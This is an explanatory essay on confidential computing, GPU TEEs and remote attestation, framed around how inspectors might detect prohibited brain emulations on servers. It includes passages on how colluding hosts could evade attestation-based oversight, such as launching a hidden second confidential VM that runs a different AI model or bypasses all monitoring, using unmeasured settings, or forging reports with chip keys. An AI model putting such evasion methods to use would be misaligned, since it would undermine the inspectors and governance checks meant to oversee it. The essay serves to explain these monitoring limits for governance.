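# Confidential computing, homomorphic encryption and the inspection of servers for prohibited digital minds

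## Who can look inside a server, and what a prohibited mind would be

Confidential computing lets people run a program on someone else's computer without its owner seeing the program's data. It depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that the hardware closes to the computer's operating system and owner. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) hides the data mathematically instead. The computer works on data that stay encrypted throughout, and only someone with the key can read the result.

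Confidential computing and homomorphic encryption can hide illegal computations as well as legal ones. If the law one day forbade running certain digital minds, such as a stolen software copy of a person's brain, an inspector looking for that copy would face the same locked hardware or ciphertext (encrypted data) that keeps out a prying computer owner. Whether anyone could still enforce the law would depend on who can see what inside a server and who is cooperating with whom.

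### The parties, and what an ordinary host can do

The host owns or operates the physical machine. The tenant runs a program on it and wants to do so without revealing its secrets. A company that runs its own programs on its own servers is both host and tenant. The inspector is an outside party with the right to check that the host and tenant obey the law. A workload is a program together with the data it is processing. If the workload is a mind, it also has interests, but it can express them only through channels that the host and tenant control.

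A cloud company seldom gives a tenant a whole computer. It runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer. In a standard setup the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An ordinary host controls both the hypervisor and the hardware, which gives it at least five powers over a tenant's program.

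- It can read the disk, since the tenant's files lie on the host's drives.
- It can copy the memory. A snapshot writes everything a virtual machine holds at one instant into a file, passwords included.
- It can pause the program between two instructions and resume it a year later. The program has no sign of the gap unless it consults an outside clock.
- It can duplicate the program by starting two virtual machines from one snapshot. Both carry on from the same instant with the same contents.
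- It can log what goes in and out. Even where the messages are encrypted, their times, sizes and destinations remain visible.

Operators routinely take snapshots as backups and briefly pause virtual machines to move them off hardware that needs repair. This does not harm a payroll program. If the program were a person, a pause would suspend that person's life without warning, and starting the same snapshot a second time would create a second person with the same memories.

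### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Security engineers sort data into three states, which are listed in *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND. Data at rest are stored on a disk, data in transit are travelling over a network, and data in use are in the computer's memory and processor while a program works on them.

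Ordinary encryption protects data well in storage and in transit, since someone who steals an encrypted disk or intercepts an encrypted message gets only ciphertext. Protecting data during computation is harder, because a processor's instructions act on plain numbers. If a processor adds two salaries encrypted with an ordinary cipher, the sum decrypts to gibberish. The program therefore has to decrypt the data first, which puts the plain data, and usually the key, in memory, where the hypervisor can copy them. With the key, the host can also read the tenant's encrypted disk.

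This gap would stay open for as long as a brain emulation ran, because the emulation's state would be constantly changing and in use. A bank, by contrast, might decrypt an account for only a few milliseconds. TEEs address the problem by encrypting memory and decrypting it only inside the protected hardware, while FHE removes the need to decrypt at all.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to check that they hold identical files. But a hash identifies only the exact file. If a thief changes one bit of a stolen brain file, its hash will no longer match the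 original's, even though the file still contains, for all practical purposes, the same person.

A key is a number that an encryption algorithm uses to encrypt or decrypt data. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key for both. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In both kinds the algorithm is usually public, so protecting the data depends on keeping the decryption key secret.

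A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a signature from a message, in practice from its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true. It also doesn't show who owns the key, so signatures usually come with certificates, which are statements of who owns a key, signed by a trusted body.

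### Brain emulation, and how far it has come

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Researchers in the field require more than similar behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs in any other way is a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The distinction would matter to an inspector, who could not easily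 tell the two apart by reading a few pages of their writing. The report expressly sets aside the question of consciousness.

No human brain emulation exists. By the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, even a minimal emulation needs an accurate connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to make one measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Automated software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that human experts had checked. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a complete human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes), and cite an estimate that scanning one within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. The method also requires a dead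 brain, cut into very thin slices. Emulation also needs recordings from living people, which cover only hundreds of individual neurons at a time.

Size is no longer the obstacle to emulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the usual figures for a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network is not an emulated human, because they derived it from magnetic resonance and diffusion imaging, which show the brain's regions and the main routes between them but cannot resolve a single synapse. To save memory, their program recalculates synapses when they are needed instead of storing them all. That works for wiring that follows a rule, but it could not recover the particular connections that distinguish one person from another, because nobody has measured them. Zanichelli and colleagues classed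 earlier runs at this scale as feasibility studies, and CerebroSim is one too. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick also finds that the main barrier is measurement, not computing power, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

The fruit fly is the most advanced case that has drawn wide public attention, and it shows how much a connectome leaves out. Researchers have now mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly, which has over 166,000 neurons. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model is based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. Mineault (2026),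 in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The 2024 model reproduces some simple behaviours, but it assumes that every neuron has the same electrical properties, and it calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. The connectome does not include the real strengths and delays.

Forecasts for larger brains vary with what the forecaster counts as success. Eon plans a mouse brain within two years. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse-grained digital twin of a mouse brain feasible within five years and gives a ten-year horizon for a primate one. For humans, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first running brain "likely in the next few decades", and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says a few decades.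 Both pieces present the findings of the 2025 state-of-the-field report, so their forecasts are hardly independent. Some projects use looser terms. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model could predict a brain's activity well and still be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

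### Three minds a law might forbid

A prohibited mind is a digital mind that the law forbids anyone to run. No human emulation exists, so every example is hypothetical. The three used below differ in what makes running the mind illegal, and so in what an inspector would have to find out.

The first case is a stolen copy. A woman has her brain scanned and stores the file with a company she trusts. A thief copies the file and runs it, and the emulation wakes up as a captive with no memory of agreeing to this. The file is contraband on the thief's machine, whatever the thief does with it.

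An unlicensed duplicate is harder to recognise. If a man allows a firm to run one emulation of him and the firm runs forty, all forty are bit-for-bit identical at the start and have the same hash. An inspector who examined any one of them would see a licensed program, so she would have to count them to discover the offence.

If a tenant runs a mind in order to torture it, the program may be lawful and the number of copies correct. The crime is in what the tenant feeds into the mind or how the tenant changes its state, so an inspector would need to know something about the data as well as the software. People already worry about the torture of much simpler systems. Mineault reports that when hobbyists set the fly connectome to playing video games in 2026, a Reddit user suggested that they were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault himself thinks that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

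### Two arrangements of mistrust

Confidential computing was developed for honest tenants who rent cloud machines and have legitimate secrets, such as medical records, that the host company's staff might look at. Google, Microsoft and Tencent all rent out confidential virtual machines, which are whole virtual computers inside a TEE. The tenant picks the software and has good reason to check that it is running unaltered. The host has a business to protect, so it wants the check to succeed. Gloria Z describes the adversary in this setting as a dishonest operator who cuts corners for commercial reasons. Locked cages and security cameras help to keep rogue employees away from the chips.

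Under inspection, the host and tenant are on the same side, hiding a workload from the inspector, and they may well be one company. Gloria Z, who writes about treaties on AI, warns that in such a setting the parties "may be the same entity or more likely to collude". Applying this to emulated minds is an analogy, but a safe one, because two parties can collude over any workload. The tenant will not complain, because it is also a culprit. The suspects own the cages and cameras and can open a server whenever they like.

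In a mixed case, a guilty tenant deceives an innocent host. An ordinary host could look into the memory and call the police, but under confidential computing the host cannot read the memory.

A tool can work as designed for a cloud customer and still be inadequate for inspecting a server. Suppose a clinic rents a confidential virtual machine to run the emulation of a patient who has consented to it. Before sending the patient's data, the clinic requests remote attestation, a signed report that contains a hash of the software the machine has loaded. If the hash matches the program the clinic built and the hardware is sound, the clinic knows that its program started unaltered in an area the host cannot read. The clinic doesn't need to know what else is running in the building.

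If the clinic is colluding with the host, an inspector who asks for the same report will still get a valid signature and the hash of an approved program, even while the host runs a stolen copy of somebody else in a second virtual machine on the same hardware. Gloria Z describes this move for AI systems, where the hypervisor can launch another confidential virtual machine that runs a different model or bypasses all monitoring, and neither machine can access the other's contents. The isolation that shields the patient from the host also prevents the approved program from detecting the second machine, so the inspector's report is accurate but contains no information about that machine.

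## How trusted hardware hides a program from the machine's owner

Suppose the clinic's confidential virtual machine runs on a server with an AMD processor. AMD's technology for such machines is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain how it works in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They write for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but most of what they describe is AMD's published design.

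SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine from a hostile hypervisor. The hypervisor still gives the virtual machine memory and processor time and carries its traffic to disks and networks, but the hardware prevents it from reading the virtual machine's data.

### From launch to encrypted memory

The AMD Secure Processor is a small second processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before they do and runs its own firmware. No program on the main cores can read its internal state, whatever that program's privileges. The Secure Processor handles the launch in four steps.

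1. It draws a random key from a hardware random number generator. Each virtual machine gets its own key, even if two of them start from identical files.
2. It loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the memory chips. The key travels over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use.
3. It takes in the virtual machine's starting contents and hashes them. This hash is the measurement that remote attestation later reports.
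4. The hypervisor then tells the main cores to run the virtual machine.

The memory controller encrypts data that a virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts data that the virtual machine reads back. The data are unencrypted only inside the processor, where the cores compute on them. Every memory request carries a number identifying the virtual machine that sent it, and the controller uses that number to select the key. A processor typically has a few hundred of these numbers, so a single chip would easily hold the keys for forty unlicensed duplicates of one person, each running in its own virtual machine.

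The processor also holds data in its registers, small stores for the values it is working on. Whenever the virtual machine pauses to let the hypervisor run, the hardware saves the registers to memory. AMD's first version, SEV, saved them unencrypted, so the hypervisor could read them. The next version, SEV-ES, encrypted them. According to *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, SEV and SEV-ES belong to the server processors AMD introduced from 2017, and SEV-SNP arrived with the 2021 generation.

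### Shutting out a host that tampers

A host can do harm without reading anything. The hypervisor maps each address the virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory. Under SEV-ES, it could save a page of ciphertext on Monday and put it back on Tuesday, and the virtual machine would decrypt the old page without detecting the change. If that page held part of an emulated patient's state, that part would revert to what it was on Monday.

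SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records, for every four-kilobyte page of memory, which virtual machine owns the page and at what address it should appear. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write to a page. It blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that the virtual machine owns, and a similar check stops disks and network cards from accessing such pages.

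The hypervisor can still assign a different page to the patient's address, but the hardware then marks the new page as one the virtual machine has not accepted. The next read from that address raises an error. Since the virtual machine had already accepted a page there, the error means that the host has interfered, and the virtual machine's software should shut down. A read from private memory therefore returns either what the virtual machine last wrote or an error.

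The same table supports four levels of privilege inside the virtual machine. A small security module at the top level can keep memory that even the tenant's own operating system cannot read or change. An inspector might want to run a monitor at that level, but the tenant chooses what to load there.

### What the host finds if it dumps the memory

On older processors, a host that copies the patient's memory gets ciphertext. This looks random but leaks information, because the same data written to the same address always produce the same ciphertext. A host that takes many dumps can therefore see which blocks have changed and which have returned to an earlier value. Researchers have used such patterns to infer secrets from SEV machines. Newer AMD processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. Intel's equivalent returns zeros when a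 read fails the page-ownership check, according to enclaive's vendor documentation page *confidentiality and integrity*.

The host can also no longer read the tenant's disk if the tenant's software encrypts it, because the disk key is now in protected memory. The host cannot on its own start a second copy of the digital mind from a memory dump, because it does not have the key to decrypt the dump. The tenant can still start as many copies as it likes.

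The hypervisor can still pause the patient, for a year or permanently, because it controls the processor's schedule. SEV-SNP is not designed to prevent this. Newer AMD processors offer a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew, which could help the patient's software detect a gap.

This protection depends on trusting AMD and whoever has physical possession of the server. Asad and colleagues point out that in a cloud the same company usually operates the hypervisor and owns the hardware, so the design guards against that company as operator but relies on it as owner. Physical attacks have already broken current TEEs.

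### What each design encloses

Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), encloses the least. According to Intel (2026), it lets an application run selected code and data in an enclave that the operating system and hypervisor cannot access. A small enclave contains little code that has to be trusted. But Gloria Z notes that early TEEs of this kind had tight memory limits and needed specially written software. Both constraints would have made them poorly suited to running a brain emulation.

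Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) enclose a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Intel uses a software module for part of the work that AMD gives to a separate processor, and this module runs in a special mode of the main processor, between the host and the virtual machine. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Asad and colleagues consider the designs similar in their underlying structure, with differences mostly in naming and firmware details.

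A confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system, so the tenant has to trust far more code than in an SGX enclave. In return, almost any program that runs on a normal server will run in a confidential virtual machine without a rewrite, which suits someone with something to hide.

### Joining a processor to an accelerator

A sizeable emulation would probably need accelerators, chips that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has its own cores and memory. The main processor's memory controller does not manage that memory, so a confidential virtual machine does not automatically protect data it sends to the GPU.

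Nvidia added a confidential mode with its H100 chip. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that this mode also requires a server processor with SEV-SNP or TDX, because the virtual machine on that processor controls the GPU. Security engineers at the company CENSUS tested TDX with an H100 on Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how the processor and GPU form one protected area.

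The GPU starts in its confidential state, and the driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret keys with it, using separate keys for each direction and for different kinds of traffic. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and leaves it in memory that the host can read. The GPU collects the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Results return the same way, so the host carries everything between the two chips but can read only ciphertext.

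Users don't have to change their programs, but they cannot easily check the system they rely on. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and they had to piece together their own description of it.

### Why many accelerators are harder to enclose

A human emulation would not fit on one GPU. Unlike the CerebroSim network, it would have to store all its synapses. Even at one byte each, 100 trillion synapses would take up 100 terabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the synapses alone would fill about 550 chips.

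Encrypting the traffic between GPUs within one server is now manageable. In April 2025, CENSUS found that Nvidia's software for the H100 did not yet support protected transfers from one GPU to another. A year later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests of a server that encrypts the traffic between its eight B200s. On four of the chips, encryption made large transfers 11 to 18 percent slower. Small messages slowed more, with the typical delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

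Small messages could matter a great deal to an emulation because neurons signal with brief spikes, which the chips would have to exchange constantly. If the emulation runs at the speed of a living brain in one-millisecond steps, each step has time for about 270 consecutive small messages without encryption, but only about 69 with it. A programmer could bundle the spikes into fewer messages or let the emulation run more slowly.

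The difficulty is greater between servers. Large computing clusters normally let a network card read a GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the first GPU to its server's processor, then to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core does all the encryption for each GPU, at about 10 gigabytes per second, and that adding threads does not speed it up. They did not measure how much this slows a workload spread over several servers. Each server is also a separate protected area, so servers must check one another before exchanging secrets. One of the technology's unsolved problems, according to Gloria Z, is that the largest AI models do not fit in a single TEE.

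A newer standard lets a device join the protected area and read private memory directly. Recent AMD processors support it for suitable devices, but it was not available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same server, once with protection and once without. They too write for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low slowdowns, though they also publish high ones. Two other papers tested AMD's SEV-SNP without a GPU. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) timed a matrix calculation, and *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ran a database query.

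| Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD processor, SEV-SNP | Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 0.8% more time | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* |
| AMD processor, SEV-SNP | One database query | 125% more processor cycles | *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* |
| Intel TDX, one B200 | Running a language model, standard software | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
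| Intel TDX, one B200 | Running a language model, adapted software | Mostly around 1% or less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Intel TDX, four B200s | Running a model with 229 billion parameters | 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Intel TDX, eight B200s | Running the same model | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Intel TDX, eight B200s | Training a language model, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
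| Intel TDX, eight B200s | Training a language model, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

GPUs calculate about as fast with protection as without it. The delays arise where data or commands cross from one chip to another. Sending a command to a GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that issued about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the programmers recorded the whole sequence so that the GPU could replay it from one command, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. An emulation that repeats the same update for every neuron at every step might benefit from the same method.

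The database query slowed down badly on an ordinary processor. Under SEV-SNP it needed 1.23 times as many instructions but 2.25 times as many cycles, because each instruction took longer on average. The paper attributes this to the ownership checks on memory pages. The matrix calculation mostly did arithmetic on data already in memory. An emulation that follows connections from neuron to neuron would jump around a very large memory, so its slowdown may be closer to the database query's. However, nobody has measured a brain emulation in a TEE, and the slowdown of other queries varies with how they move data.

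These slowdowns would hardly deter anyone from hiding a large emulation. Someone who can pay for 550 GPUs is unlikely to give up because the work takes 10 percent longer, and might well accept it taking twice as long. The emulated person would not notice the slowdown unless they could consult an outside clock. The restrictions on traffic between servers are a more serious obstacle because they make a large hidden emulation slow and awkward to build, though still possible.

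### What the host can still see

A TEE hides the contents of a computation, but the resources the host must supply still reveal a good deal about it.

- Memory size: the hypervisor hands out every page, so it knows how much memory the virtual machine has.
- Running time: the hypervisor schedules the virtual machine and sees when it stops, for how long, and for what general kind of reason.
- Power draw: the host pays the electricity bill and can meter each server. Asad and Grunseid found that protection does not raise a GPU's power draw, and sometimes lowers it because the chip spends more time waiting.
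- Network and disk traffic: like any host, it can log the times, sizes and destinations of encrypted messages.
- Access patterns: the hypervisor can track which pages the virtual machine touches and in what order.

AMD does not claim to hide access patterns. The threat table in its SEV-SNP white paper, which the programming site Rust Digger reproduces, does not mark page tracking or the use of performance counters to recognise a workload as threats the design covers. Performance counters tally events inside the processor. Newer processors close them off, but on older ones they can reveal secrets as well as the type of workload, because some operations run differently depending on the values they process.

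Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip-hours, accelerator types, the network layout between GPUs, power draw and bandwidth. Classifiers trained on readings like these have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work. Some of the readings, such as how busy an accelerator's cores are, may also be unavailable to a host that is locked out. Power draw alone is even less informative, since AI training can look like a climate simulation by that measure.

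No training set exists for human emulations. The host could rule out some cases, since a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory could not hold 100 terabytes of synapse data. If a tenant kept hundreds of GPUs busy for months with constant small messages between them, the host might suspect a brain simulation, but it could not tell whether the simulation was a person, let alone a stolen one.

The unlicensed duplicates might leave a clearer trace. Forty virtual machines of the same size with similar loads would suggest forty copies of the same program. The host still could not tell that the program was an emulation of a man with a licence for only one copy, and the tenant could hide the number of copies by running several in each virtual machine. Torture would be even harder to detect. An emulation's load might well vary with its experiences, as activity in a living brain does, but no one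 knows which patterns of power use would indicate distress.

### Companies that cannot see their own users' data

Several large services already work this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and WhatsApp's Private Processing offers AI features such as message summaries. Google also runs a private AI service. Gloria Z compared the companies' published designs in June 2026 and found that all three services were in production and followed a similar pattern.

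The user's phone requests an attestation report from the server and checks it. It then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area, so the company's other machines carry only ciphertext. To make the check meaningful, the company publishes a log of the software it runs or gives outsiders a way to audit the code. The designs also remove operating system features that an employee could use to get in, such as remote login. Some route requests through relays that hide the user's identity, which makes it harder for the company to steer a particular user to a doctored server. Apple and Google both describe extending the protection to accelerators.

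Microsoft sells a similar arrangement to other businesses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing which versions of the model, supporting software and standing instructions it has approved.

A rented confidential virtual machine runs whatever program the tenant loads. In the Apple, WhatsApp and Google services, the company chooses the program and users supply only data, so a user could not load a stolen emulation. But these services make it normal for a company to say that its staff cannot look inside its own servers. A firm running a stolen emulation could tell an inspector the same thing, and it might be true of everyone there except the person who loaded the program.

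## How remote attestation works and what it depends on

An inspector who cannot look inside a server can still ask it for remote attestation, the signed report that the clinic requests before sending its patient's data.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) names the parties to remote attestation in its internet standard RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that supplies the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. The endorser vouches for the hardware, and the reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, uses the same names.

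In the clinic's case, the rented server is the attester and AMD is the endorser. The clinic fills the other roles, and it supplies the reference values because it built the software. An inspector could take over the checking, but she would need reference values from someone other than the suspect.

### From the challenge to the secret

The clinic has encrypted the patient's emulation and must decide whether to give the server the key. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long, whereas a real one has at least 64.

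The clinic starts by sending the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before, in this case 71c4. The server has to include the nonce in its report, so a dishonest host cannot reply with a report it saved last month, when the server was still running the approved software.

The measurement dates from when the virtual machine started. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it, and the hash goes into a register that programs can add to but cannot reset. The rule for adding a layer is:

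new register value = hash(old register value, followed by the layer's hash)

The register starts at 0000. The first layer is the firmware, whose hash is 3a9f, so the register becomes hash(0000 3a9f), which is 81d2. The operating system's hash is c07e, so the next value is hash(81d2 c07e), or 5b66. The table shows the whole sequence twice, first with the original emulator (the program that runs the patient's brain file) and then with a copy in which someone has changed one byte.

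| Layer | Hash of approved layer | Register | Hash after the change | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3a9f | 81d2 | 3a9f | 81d2 |
| Operating system | c07e | 5b66 | c07e | 5b66 |
| Emulator | 7f12 | e3a0 | d85a | 0b97 |
| Settings file | 19d4 | 4c8b | 19d4 | a6f1 |

The settings file is the same in both runs, but the final register value differs because it depends on every earlier layer and on their order. An attacker cannot restore the expected value by loading one more layer, since nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. Real designs use a launch measurement to record the virtual machine's starting contents and several registers to record what loads afterwards.

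The virtual machine now requests a report from the hardware containing the measurement 4c8b, the nonce 71c4, the version of the chip's security firmware and whether debug mode is on. The clinic requires debug mode to be off because it lets the host read the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine also creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report, so that the clinic can encrypt a secret that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

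On an AMD server, the Secure Processor signs the report with a key unique to the chip. Intel uses a separate program, called the quoting enclave, to sign it. IBM's *ビットとバイトを超えて*, a Japanese-language guide to Intel's version, describes an otherwise similar exchange that starts with the nonce and ends when the server receives the secret.

AMD issues a chain of certificates to show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. The clinic already has the root public key and uses it to check each certificate in turn.

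Finally, the clinic compares the report with its own records. The nonce is the one it sent, the firmware is recent enough, and the measurement, 4c8b, matches the reference value. The clinic then uses the virtual machine's public key to encrypt the key to the patient's file, and sends the encrypted key to the virtual machine.

If someone has changed one byte of the emulator, the chip still signs the report and the certificates are still valid. But the measurement, a6f1, doesn't match the clinic's reference value, so the clinic keeps the key. The clinic can't tell from the mismatch whether someone added a back door or corrected a spelling mistake. An honest update would also change the measurement, so the clinic has to calculate a new reference value for every release.

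A verifier needs privileges that it can grant or withhold, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for secure hardware. Attestation does nothing for security if the verifier files the results where nobody reads them. The clinic can withhold the patient's file from a server that fails the check. An inspector has nothing comparable to withhold from a thief, so a failed check would have to carry some penalty. The failure would also need to be checked again, since the article warns that one mistaken result can lead to hardware worth millions being condemned.

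### What a valid report proves

If every check passes, the clinic knows that a genuine AMD chip of a particular type and firmware version loaded software with the measurement 4c8b into a confidential virtual machine with debug mode off. It also knows that the chip signed the report after the clinic sent its nonce. Both conclusions assume that the chip works as designed and that nobody else can use its key.

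The report does not show what the software does. The clinic knows that 4c8b identifies its own emulator, but nobody else can tell from the number what the program is. If the emulator has a fault that sends the patient's memories to a stranger, it will still match its reference value.

The attestation report does not show what data the software receives after it is measured. A general-purpose emulator has the same measurement whichever brain file the tenant loads into it, which limits what an inspector can learn about minds from attestation. The report also does not cover anything else on the server, such as a second virtual machine.

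Spina and colleagues point out that most attestation examines a program only once, usually when it starts, though the program may later load unauthorised code or begin sending data out. They propose checking at regular intervals for as long as the program runs. A checking program would run inside the protected area or next to it, examine the operating system and applications, and publish only a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail, so the private details would stay inside.

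On AMD machines, the checker could run at the top privilege level, where the tenant's operating system could not access it. An inspector would also have to verify the measurement of the checker itself. In May 2026 the framework was still a draft for public comment.

The report doesn't show where the machine is either. Its certificate can identify the chip, and Intel notes that owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. An inspector could list the chips in a building during a visit and accept later reports only from those chips. She would then know which chip had signed each report, but not whether it was still in the building.

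### Connecting a hash to a program someone has read

According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash is meaningful only when people can connect it to something like an audit. The clinic can trust the hash 4c8b because its own programmers wrote the emulator. An inspector would have to read the emulator's source code or rely on someone who had.

The server runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The inspector therefore needs to know that the harmless code she read produced the binary that the chip measured.

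A reproducible build lets the inspector check for herself that the measured program matches its published source code. The developers release the code and use hashes to specify the exact compiler, libraries and build scripts. Anyone who builds the program from these gets the same binary, bit for bit. The inspector can build it on her own computer, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

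Most software builds aren't reproducible. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name, for instance, so two honest people can compile the same source and get different hashes. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which a service such as GitHub Actions builds the program and signs a statement of which source it used. The inspector then has to trust that service too.

Transparency logs address the risk that a company will publish a harmless program but secretly run an altered version for one patient. Such a log is a public list of software releases that nobody can edit later without detection. If the patient's software refuses to connect to any program missing from the log, the company must either publish the altered version's hash in the log or lose the connection.

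A log prevents an operator from hiding that it used a malicious version of the software, but the Trusted Computing Group points out that it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. The group suggests that vendors pay for a single trusted audit that all their customers can rely on.

These arrangements work best when the user has an independent reason to check the log. A company running a stolen emulation for itself has no such user and would connect its own software without checking, so the log would be useful only if an inspector demanded reports.

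Companies may also object to publishing source code that contains trade secrets. Gloria Z considers whether auditors could do without the secret parts of an AI system. One argument is that a model's numbers are only inputs to arithmetic, so an auditor can examine the arithmetic without seeing the numbers. But the surrounding software is complicated, and an auditor who sees only part of it may not be able to tell whether it works correctly. Similarly, an inspector might examine an emulator without seeing anyone's brain file. This would protect a lawful patient's privacy, but the inspector would not know who the patient was.

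### Settings left out of the measurement

A program can match its reference value and still behave differently if someone has changed a setting that the measurement does not cover. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

The relevant settings include feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off; environment variables, which a program reads from its surroundings; and the options in the command that starts the program. The measurement needs to include any of these settings that affect security.

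Suppose the clinic's emulator backs up the patient every night and sends the backup to a configurable address. If the address is in the measured settings file, changing it changes the final register value, and the clinic will notice. But if the emulator gets the address from the host each time it starts, the host can supply its own address and receive a copy of the patient every night while the report still shows 4c8b. If the emulator doesn't encrypt the backups itself, the host can also run them.

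Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker can exploit one without breaking any cryptography. She describes a fix by Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services. Tinfoil's measurement covers a configuration file and a small program that runs before anything else. The program enforces the file's requirements, requests attestation from attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the evidence that the hardware signs. This approach covers much more of the running system, but the developers still have to think of every setting that matters.

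Badly designed hashing can cause a similar problem with large data files. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two significantly different AI models the same hash even though the hash function itself is sound. Similarly, if a scheme for emulations hashed a list of synapse strengths but not which neurons each synapse joins, two emulated brains with the same strengths but different wiring would have the same hash.

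### The chip maker holds the root keys

The clinic trusts the server's report because AMD vouches for the chip. According to Gloria Z, anyone who has a chip's key or can certify a new one could in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without the chip. An AMD insider with that power could certify a report of 4c8b from a server that does not exist, and the report would pass all the clinic's checks.

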